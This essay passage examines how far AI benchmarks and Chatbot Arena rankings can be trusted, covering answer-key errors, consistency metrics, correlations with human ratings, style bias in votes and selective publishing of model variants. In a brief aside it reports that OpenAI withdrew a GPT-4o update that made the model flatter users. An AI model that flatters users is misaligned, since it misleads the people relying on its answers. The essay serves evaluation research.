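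The exam's organisers later ran their own check and put the error rate at 18%, according to a September 2025 update to the post. The rate on the same questions rose to 25% when they counted an answer as disputed if a single expert disagreed, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many experts it takes to overturn an answer. A published paper can also be wrong, so an answer that contradicts one isn't always a mistake. Even at an 18% error rate, a model that was always right would score only about 82% on these questions.

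FutureHouse blamed the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam on the way the organisers selected questions, which favoured those that leading models got wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and models answer 80% of the 950 sound ones correctly. The organisers discard those 760 questions. Models rarely match a wrong key, so nearly all of the 50 bad questions stay in alongside 190 sound ones, and the error rate rises from 5% to about 21%. Careful review could remove the bad questions, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. FutureHouse has since released a smaller set of vetted questions.

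FrontierMath had a similar problem. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If a model lost the point on all 19 because of these errors, it could have scored at most 62% on the old version, even with no mistakes of its own. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was therefore better than it looked, and the rise in scores to 97.6% is partly due to repairs to the test.

Error rates from different audits are hard to compare, because "invalid" can cover anything from a clumsy sentence to a false answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that found 2% of the questions in MMLU's mathematics section and 42% of those in GSM8K to be invalid. But GPT 5.5 scored 99% on GSM8K problems in the experiment by Tack and colleagues, so most of the 42% can't simply have wrong answers in the key, unless the model has memorised those answers.

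Developers can use models' failures to find bad questions. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a method that picks out questions that unusually many models get wrong and has a language model screen them before people review them. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions it flagged were faulty.

### Being right every time

Even when the answer key is correct, a high average score doesn't show how often a model will fail the same user. If a model is right 97% of the time and each try is independent, its chance of being right four times in a row is 0.97^4, or about 89%. But if it always fails on the same 3% of questions and never on the others, it will be right four times in a row on 97% of questions.

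Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured this kind of consistency in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). Their benchmark has 544 short prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill.

Each model answered every prompt six times. For a prompt with c correct answers, the researchers calculated the probability that four of the six answers, drawn at random without replacement, are all correct. This probability is C(c,4) / C(6,4), where C(c,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. It is 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. Multiplying the probabilities for a family's four prompts gives its score, called *family pass^4*. The benchmark score is the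 average over all families, and it estimates how often a model would get all 16 tries in a family right, four on each prompt.

The measure is strict. A model that answers three prompts perfectly and fails one of six tries on the fourth has an average accuracy of 95.8% on the family, but a family pass^4 of 1/3.

| Model | One try | Four tries on one prompt | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
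| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five of the 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on all 16 tries. GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 97.8% on a single try, would have scored only 70% on all 16 if its failures had been independent (0.978^16). It scored higher because it mostly fails on the same prompts every time, so asking again rarely helps.

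GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points when one try is scored and by 29.4 when all 16 tries must succeed. The wider gap overstates the extra separation, because the margins of error also grow, from 1.5 to 4.3 points for Astra and from 2.6 to 7.6 for Opus. The stricter measure still separates these two models more clearly, but the margins of the top two models overlap on both measures.

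Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. That share is partly due to the choice of prompts, 58% of which include an image. But visual errors also seem harder to fix with more reasoning. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its score by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3.1 on vision. A model judge assigned the causes of the errors, and a second model judge agreed in 84% of cases.

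These results don't show that people are more consistent than models, because the four people who tried each original prompt answered it once, not 16 times. Their answers were correct 90.8% of the time, below the leading models' accuracy on one try. Kelly and colleagues also kept only prompts that at least one model had failed, so the failure rates don't apply to everyday requests.

Choosing prompts that way risks collecting faulty questions, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam, but here the researchers checked much more thoroughly. After the trials with people, they audited the remaining 251 families and dropped 115 for ambiguous wording, wrong answers and similar faults. In one family that survived, 15 of the 18 models fail on the same variant. A wrong answer key would produce that pattern, but Kelly and colleagues checked the family by hand and found it sound.

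### Private and renewed questions

Keeping questions private makes contamination less likely. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their prompts and withheld the other 432. But privacy is often partial. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 non-public problems in the original Tier 4. There is no sign that this helped its models. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, and Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant.

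Keeping a benchmark private also shuts out people who might find mistakes. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor argues that benchmarks need outside corrections as much as open-source software does, but acknowledges that this is hard to combine with private data. FrontierMath's errors remained until Epoch reviewed its own problem set with the help of AI. A partly public set like Google's is a reasonable compromise, since outsiders can at least inspect a sample.

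New questions help only until models can learn the answers in training. No model trained before August 2026 could have learned a solution to the 68 Erdős problems, because none was known. Epoch AI expects solutions to enter training data over time, and plans to compare later models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training ended. This keeps the comparison fair but shrinks the test each time someone solves a problem.

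Neither remedy widens what a benchmark tests. Epoch warns that the Erdős problems are not a sample of all mathematics. The questions in Humanity's First Exam, private or public, are single messages with short answers that a grader can check against a reference.

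## Whether benchmark scores still predict human judgement

A narrow test can still be useful if its scores predict something broader. Few users need an assistant to solve a word problem about snowballs. But if the assistants that solve such problems also write the letters people prefer, a developer can run the cheap benchmark and skip the expensive human evaluation. This is the best argument for standard benchmarks, because it requires only that their scores rise and fall with human judgement, not that the tests resemble ordinary use.

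### Four Llama 2 models and 2,104 annotators

In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether benchmark scores predict human judgement. They used four chat models from Meta's older Llama 2 family, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, and collected requests in areas such as factual questions, code, writing and safety. One request was for a minestrone recipe, and another was to make a sentence about a parking dispute friendlier.

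Paid annotators compared each model's answers with those of GPT-3.5, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer Llama) to 7 (strongly prefer GPT-3.5). The 2,104 annotators judged 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 multi-turn comparisons, with at least three people judging each one.

The researchers also ran the four models on 160 benchmarks, counting the parts of collections such as MMLU separately. They averaged each model's human ratings within 55 areas and subcategories of request. They then calculated the correlation between the four models' scores on each benchmark and their average ratings for each kind of request, which gave 8,800 correlations.

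Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings. Among the best predictors were MMLU's questions on nutrition and sociology and several tests of common sense and reading comprehension. There were two kinds of exception:

- Ratings for safety, and for requests meant to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, mostly fell as benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that existing safety benchmarks may be poor.
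- Ratings for language assistance, which includes the parking request, and for open question answering had little relation to most benchmarks. The result for open questions surprised the researchers, since some of their benchmarks consist of such questions.

They then fitted a linear regression to three of the models and used it to predict people's ratings of the fourth, leaving out each model in turn. Most predictions were close. They concluded that benchmarks can serve as "fast and cheap proxies" for human evaluation.

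### What four models can show

Thousands of comparisons make each model's average rating precise, but every correlation is still computed from only four points. The usual significance test for a correlation r from n points uses t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²). With four points, t must exceed 4.30 to be significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation above 0.95. If two unrelated quantities both follow bell curves, every value of r between −1 and 1 is equally likely when n is 4, so one unrelated pair in ten would have a correlation above 0.8. Comparing rankings instead of scores doesn't help much, because four models have only 24 possible orders, and a benchmark would exactly match the human order by luck one time in 24.

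The same uncertainty applies to the exceptions. A correlation near zero for language assistance is weak evidence that benchmarks miss it.

Model size is a better explanation for so many positive correlations than luck, which is still unlikely. The four models differ little except in size, and larger models are better at most things, so anything that rises with size will tend to correlate with the human ratings. This includes the electricity each model uses per answer, which wouldn't help anyone choose between two assistants of the same size.

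Schaeffer and colleagues also used singular value decomposition to look for independent patterns in their table of correlations. They found three and interpreted them as dimensions of performance, including a general ability and a safety dimension. But a table based on four models can't contain more than three patterns, and random numbers would also have produced three. Calculating a correlation begins by subtracting the mean from each list of four scores, so the resulting numbers sum to zero and any three determine the fourth. Each list can therefore vary in only three independent ways, and so can a table built from such lists.

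The regressions have a related weakness. Each was fitted to only three models, with about 150 benchmark scores per model, so countless different regressions would have fitted perfectly. The predictions may have worked simply because ratings change smoothly with size. Anyone who knew the ratings of the 7-billion and 34-billion models could guess that the 13-billion model would fall between them. Schaeffer and colleagues warn against over-interpreting these results.

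All four Llama models had gone through the same kinds of conversational training, so the study also can't test Zheng and colleagues' point that benchmarks miss its effect.

### A general factor across benchmarks

Analyses of much larger groups of models mostly lack human ratings, but they at least show whether benchmarks agree with each other. If the benchmarks all reflect one general ability, that ability probably also affects what people think of an assistant.

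Different benchmarks rank models fairly similarly. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs across categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks order two randomly chosen models differently about 23% of the time.

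Researchers use principal component analysis to measure how much the benchmarks share. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half of the variation. All of its large weights are positive, so it looks like general capability.

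The other half is partly noise, but probably not entirely. The second component, which was borderline significant, was high for models that are good at operating software and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest values all belonged to versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 was at the opposite end. Two models with the same general capability could therefore suit quite different users.

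*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found a much stronger general factor, which captured 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. One reason is that newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, which makes any two benchmarks correlate. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model was above or below the line, which reduced the general factor's share to 77%.

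Krakauer also suggests that the factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, it captured 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven released over the following months, and 64% among four released later. But Krakauer acknowledges that the last figure has the same problem as the Llama study. The scores of four models can vary along at most three dimensions, so the largest must capture at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are.

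After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that the remaining correlations between the five benchmarks averaged −0.24, and took this as a sign of specialised abilities that the factor had hidden. The average by itself shows very little, because when five benchmarks contribute almost equally to a factor, removing it leaves remainders that sum to about zero for each model, and the correlations between five such remainders average about −1/4. Individual pairs are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond, two tests of difficult reasoning, still correlated at 0.59, while GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, correlated at −0.80.

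Model size inflates the agreement between benchmarks much as release dates do. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* analyses the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after the analysis removed the part of each score that size predicts. In terms of swapped pairs, that is a rise from about 27% to 33%. The thesis describes the general factor as a proxy for size, which seems too strong, because the largest factor shrank by only about a fifth when size was taken out. (Size here means the number of parameters, so the amount of training data may account for some of the rest.)

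A single number probably can't describe a model adequately, but nobody has established how many are needed. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, uses four, one each for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. They predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did. Part of the improvement may come from including human test-takers, who find abstract puzzles easy and scientific questions hard, while many models show the reverse. Scores exist for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and the analysis produced a single set of axes only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that new releases in a model family usually improve on earlier ones.

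How far these findings carry over to human judgement depends on why the general factor exists. Epoch AI suggests that models may have a single underlying ability, in which case a model that improves at mathematics should also improve at writing a letter to a landlord. Or developers may be working separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would then still rise together, but they would be a poor guide to any ability developers had neglected. Scores would look similar under either explanation, but Epoch AI sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second, since Anthropic's work on agentic programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

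### Sound rankings from unsound scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks on the narrower ground that the ranking of models often carries over to new data even when the scores don't. In an October interview, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them broken but fixable. His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) sets out the critics' case, including that researchers tune models to popular tests until the scores give a distorted picture of ability. He accepts these criticisms in an essay of the same title (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems).

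The evidence comes mainly from image recognition. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* describes a 2019 experiment in which Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, the field's standard benchmark. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models barely changed. Hardt also cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

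Hardt does not think current benchmarks rank chat assistants reliably enough for a buyer to ignore errors in the scores and choose the top model. In the ImageNet era, competing models trained on the same data, but language models train on different and mostly undisclosed collections of text, so one may lead because it saw more material resembling the test.

The other difficulty is that a language benchmark usually combines many tasks, and Hardt notes that adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order at the top. This can happen when the benchmark averages ranks. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third. A's average rank is (1 + 1 + 2) / 3, or 1.33, and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Suppose two weak models then join, coming last on the first two tasks but finishing between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2, while B's average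 stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead even though neither A nor B has changed.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) report in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that existing benchmarks rank models in contradictory ways even when they are meant to test similar skills. To correct for unequal preparation, they propose giving every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it, so that the score reflects the model's potential. This makes sense for a developer choosing a model to train further, but it is less useful to someone choosing a finished assistant, who will use the model as it comes.

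### Exam questions answered with an assistant's help

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) examined whether a model's benchmark score predicts how well people do when they use it. It used 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement, and the main study had 650 participants. Each person answered some questions alone and others with help from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Participants could write to the assistant however they liked but couldn't paste in the question, and they earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Including pilot studies, the dataset has 7,336 conversations.

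The researchers also tested both models alone, 50 times per question. When they required the model to reply with a single letter, as many leaderboards do, its accuracy differed from that of people using it by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the model answer freely reduced the difference to 10 points. The table shows accuracy with free answers, next to the accuracy of people who consulted the assistant straight away:

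| Subject | GPT-4o alone | Llama alone | People with GPT-4o | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 99% | 88% | 92% | 86% |
| High school mathematics | 85% | 64% | 70% | 62% |
| College mathematics | 73% | 41% | 52% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 97% | 62% | 84% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 72% | 49% | 79% | 72% |

GPT-4o's average lead of 25 points on the benchmark shrank to 9 when people used the models, and to 5 among people who had first tried each question themselves. GPT-4o still ranked first, which fits Hardt's view, although two models are too few to test it well. A company deciding whether the larger model is worth its price would need to know the size of the lead, which the benchmark greatly overstates.

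Individual questions were harder to predict. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy alone and people's accuracy with it was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if using the model gave the same results as testing it. Adding people's unaided accuracy to the prediction raised the correlation to only 0.55 to 0.63.

Much of the difference came from how people asked. Chang and colleagues counted a conversation as matching the benchmark if the user repeated the question almost exactly, the model answered it, and the user submitted that answer. Only 34% of conversations matched. When users missed a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own, it had given them the correct answer only 36% of the time. These users had often asked a related question instead or left out a fact needed for the calculation.

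People also made up for some of the models' mistakes. On questions that a model almost always got wrong alone, users who reached the right answer had sometimes spotted the model's error. In nearly half of these cases, the model answered correctly after the user reworded the question. This helps explain why people using Llama did about as well in mathematics as Llama alone, even though they too left things out.

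The ban on pasting probably widened the gap, since many real users would paste in a written exam question. Chang and colleagues wanted to imitate someone who has a question in mind and no text to copy, which seems closer to most everyday requests. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. The study also measures whether people reach a correct answer, not whether they like the assistant.

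Chang and colleagues also replaced the participants with a simulated user. Before they trained it on real conversations, it made too few of the mistakes people make, and its results overestimated how well people would do. This supports Laban and colleagues' suspicion that their own simulations understate the losses in real use.

### How users rate the assistants they choose

Satisfaction with an assistant depends on more than the accuracy of its answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 users in late 2025 about seven assistants. Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek had the highest satisfaction ratings, with no statistically significant difference between them. Users said they were drawn to ChatGPT by its interface, Claude by the quality of its answers, DeepSeek by recommendations and Grok by its content policy. Among those who gave complete answers about usage, 82.4%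 used at least two assistants.

Awan and colleagues contrast the similar ratings with the companies' unequal benchmark results, but their survey is too small to support much of a contrast. They compare assistants using a second wave of 237 responses, in which only about 45 people rated Claude and 41 rated DeepSeek. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point on the five-point scale, samples this small would usually miss a half-point difference once the researchers allowed for making 21 comparisons. Most respondents came from online technology communities, and people rated only assistants they had recently used, so the ratings leave out anyone who gave up on an assistant long ago.

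Habit also affects the ratings. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher than people who had switched to it from a competitor. No test of the model's answers could predict that difference. A developer who wants to know which answers people prefer needs to hide the models' names from raters, as Chatbot Arena does.

### Which comparisons benchmarks can settle

Benchmarks predict human judgement most reliably when the models differ greatly in size or age. Few people would prefer the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to GPT-6 Astra for general use, and almost any benchmark would rank the two correctly. Buyers more often choose between similar models, where the same benchmark is less useful.

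Benchmark scores can be much worse at predicting human preference among models with similar scores than across all models. If the correlation across all models is R, and the relationship is linear with even scatter, the correlation within a group whose scores have u times the standard deviation is Ru / √(1 − R² + R²u²). For a buyer considering only models whose scores are a quarter as spread out, a correlation of 0.9 would fall to 0.46. Choosing the higher-scoring of two random models from that group would then give the less popular one about 35% of the time, compared with 14% across all models. Saturation makes this worse by narrowing the gaps between the leading models' scores.

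Scores are also weak evidence when models differ mainly in their conversational training, or when the buyer cares about something the benchmark leaves out, such as tone or safety. Even with a correct ranking, a company can't tell how much better its staff would do with the leading model, as the shrinking gap between GPT-4o and Llama shows. For these comparisons, developers still need people to use the assistants or judge their answers.

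## Rankings built from users' votes

Chatbot Arena, a website that Zheng and colleagues opened in 2023, has become the best-known source of chat assistant rankings. It uses a statistical formula to turn visitors' votes into ratings. The site later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. By 22 November 2026, its text ranking covered 427 models and was based on more than 9.2 million votes, according to Arena (2026).

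### From a vote to a rating

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where visitors type any request and see answers from two models side by side. They vote for one, call a tie or mark both as bad. If they can't decide, they may keep chatting before they vote. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and it discards conversations that mention a model or its maker. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise comparison because so many strangers would not all apply the same marking scale.

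Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a rating R and predicts the outcome of any pairing:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings mean even odds. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or about 64%, of comparisons. A lead of 200 points means 76%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. Reward models in RLHF use the same curve, but one unit of reward corresponds to about 174 rating points.

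The 400-point scale comes from Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts ratings after each game. The site used Elo at first but now fits all the votes at once, choosing the ratings that make the recorded results most probable. If A had won 64 of 100 comparisons with B and there were no other votes, the best-fitting gap would be about 100 points. The ratings also allow predictions for two models that were never compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time.

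Every rating has a margin of error. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had 1,507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505 ± 4 from 72,099, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology outlet. The difference is too small to establish which model is better. Arena now lists each model's rank with the best and worst ranks that the margins allow.

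The leading models have similar scores. On 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520, and the tenth model had 1,501. By the formula, Carbon would beat Argon in 51% of comparisons and the tenth model in 54%.

### What voting adds to a fixed test

Voting needs no answer key, so it can cover the letters, advice and brainstorming that closed-ended benchmarks leave out. It also uses new requests every day, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test. Chiang and colleagues grouped the requests into 600 topic clusters, including poetry, programming and medical questions, and the largest held only about 1% of them.

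Some topics separate models much better than others. In a small test with 30 requests per topic, where a model judged the answers instead of voters, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on 97% of requests to program a game in Python but on only 53% of requests for film recommendations. A model's overall rating therefore depends on what visitors ask, and a different mix of requests could reverse the order of two models with different strengths.

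The voters aren't typical users. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites a released set of 33,000 conversations that has dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The conversations are also short (1.3 turns on average in the early data), so the votes reveal little about the drop in performance that Laban and colleagues found when people give details over several messages.

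### What a vote measures

A vote records which of two responses a visitor preferred. Many people ask a question because they don't know the answer, and the site doesn't require them to check the responses before voting.

Chiang and colleagues tested how much this matters. They had graduate students rejudge 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, and another 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, used a search engine to check facts, and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. The visitors' votes agreed with the students' verdicts 73% to 83% of the time. The students agreed with each other 90% of the time on the Llama comparisons and 79% on the GPT-3.5 comparisons. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

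Those mistakes mostly helped the weaker model. GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of the visitors' votes against Llama 2 13B, but 87% of one student's verdicts and 89% of the other's. That is a lead of about 255 rating points among visitors and 330 to 370 among the students, who checked the answers. The order stayed the same because the two models were so unequal. A much smaller effect could change which of two closely matched models leads.

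Surge AI gives a harsher estimate, having disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it reviewed. In one case, the voter had preferred an answer that misreported what Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells evaluation by its own trained raters, so it has an interest in this result. Disagreement also doesn't prove that a vote was wrong, since the graduate students sometimes disagreed even after checking the facts, often because a request had no single right answer.

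Experiments with deliberately flawed answers avoid that ambiguity. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models rate such answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that people noticed fewer factual errors in text with a more assertive tone.

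Wu and Aji replaced the overall verdict with separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy. This made the language models' judgements of accuracy considerably better. But asking about accuracy directly is little help to a reader who doesn't spot the error, and the crowd workers' judgements did not improve significantly.

### Length, formatting and tone

By 2024 some small models ranked surprisingly high on the site. The researchers who ran it suspected that visitors were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a correction that estimates the effect of style from the votes and removes it from the ratings.

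The method adds measures of style to the Bradley–Terry formula. For each comparison, the researchers record how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. They divide the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, then rescale the result. An answer of 520 tokens (words or word fragments) counts as barely longer than one of 500, while 40 tokens against 20 is a large difference. The researchers then estimate each model's rating and the effect of each style feature together. A model that wins only when its answers are longer gets a lower rating than its wins and losses alone would give it.

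Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong, a length advantage of one unit on the rescaled measure raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, as much as a 43-point rating lead would. After the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

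The correction may remove too much. Some answers are longer because they explain more or work through the problem step by step, and LMSYS acknowledges that the method can't separate this from padding. Separating the two would take an experiment that varied length while keeping the substance the same. The ratings also still reflect any quality that the researchers don't measure, such as a confident tone. Still, the corrected ranking seems the better guide for most buyers, because a developer can make answers longer far more easily than more accurate. The correction is now part of the site's default text ranking, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. A rival ranking described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also corrects for length and formatting, and for how long an answer takes to load.

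Tone affects votes too. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of answers on the site in 2025. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more often than they lost to them, perhaps because some visitors had asked the model to insult them.

Those win rates don't isolate the effect of tone, since cheerful answers may also be longer or come from better models. When Chen and colleagues accounted for style and model strength together, a very positive tone had a coefficient of only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. The number of emojis had almost no effect.

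### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta showed how far a developer could tune a model to these preferences. It entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, which came second on the site, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that people who tried the public version found it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that had won the votes. According to Surge AI, the experimental version answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis but never got to the point.

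The site's operators published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, they wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that they also added the public version to the site, where it ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

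The experimental version was among the models that dropped when Chen and colleagues corrected for style and tone. Its emojis probably weren't what won the votes, given how little effect they had across the site. Meta had labelled the model as experimental, so the main problem was that its rank told people almost nothing about the model they could actually use. (In the same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users.)

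### Publishing the best of many variants

Meta had also tried many versions before the launch. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private Meta variants on the site in March 2025, plus 16 in the site's separate ranking for questions about images. Google had ten between January and March. A developer could see each variant's score, release whichever variant it liked and leave the other scores unpublished.

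Testing several variants of a model and reporting only the best score can raise a rating even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten identical models under different names, and each receives 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents. Each should win half its comparisons, but chance gives the winning share a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. Near 50%, one percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so each rating has a standard error of about 11 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the developer can expect its best score to be about 17 points too high.

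The same calculation gives the expected excess for other numbers of variants and votes:

| Identical variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

In the ranking of 22 November 2026, an extra 17 points would have moved the tenth model up to third.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena's operators object in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the scores don't really differ. They are right, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can publish only the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of random difference.

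LMArena's reply is stronger on the size and duration of the effect. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table. The gain also fades as the released model collects new votes, because those votes weren't used to select it. If the winner of the ten-variant test gets 9,000 more votes, the original 1,000 make up a tenth of its total, and the expected excess falls from 17 points to less than 2.

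Singh and colleagues suggest much larger gains, but their figures are hard to reconcile. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary of the simulations, but about 50 points from 20 variants in their main text. LMArena objects that the gain depends on how much the researchers assume the variants differ. That objection seems right, and it leads to the main disagreement, over variants that really do differ.

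If the true ratings of the ten variants have a standard deviation of 15 points and each variant again gets 1,000 votes, the best score will be about 29 points above the variants' average true rating. Roughly 10 of those points are luck and would disappear with new votes, but the other 19 reflect a real difference in what voters prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit because the site has helped the developer find its best model. Singh and colleagues consider it unfair to a competitor that enters only one model, and they suspect that the selected variant may suit the site's voters better without being better in general. When they tested two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059.

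Both arguments have some force. A developer that tests several versions of a model on users and keeps the favourite ends up with a model people like. But the ranking then depends partly on how many versions each developer could test. Willison adds that withholding the other versions' scores hides useful information about how good a developer is at building models.

### Unequal access to data

Private testing also gives developers data. A company that runs its own model for the site receives the requests that visitors send to it, so it collects more training material when it tests more variants and its models appear more often. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of comparisons.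 The highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%.

The data could help a developer prepare for the test because the same requests often recur. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of the training data came from the site. They tested them on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests from visitors, with GPT-4o as the judge. The version trained without data from the site won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, while the version that got 70% of its training data from the site won 49.9%. The latter scored slightly lower on MMLU, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%.

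LMArena rightly points out that this experiment used no human votes and so doesn't show that ratings on the site would rise as much. However, Arena-Hard's rankings correlate very closely with the site's. The experiment does show that training on visitors' requests can greatly improve a model's results on similar requests without improving its general knowledge.

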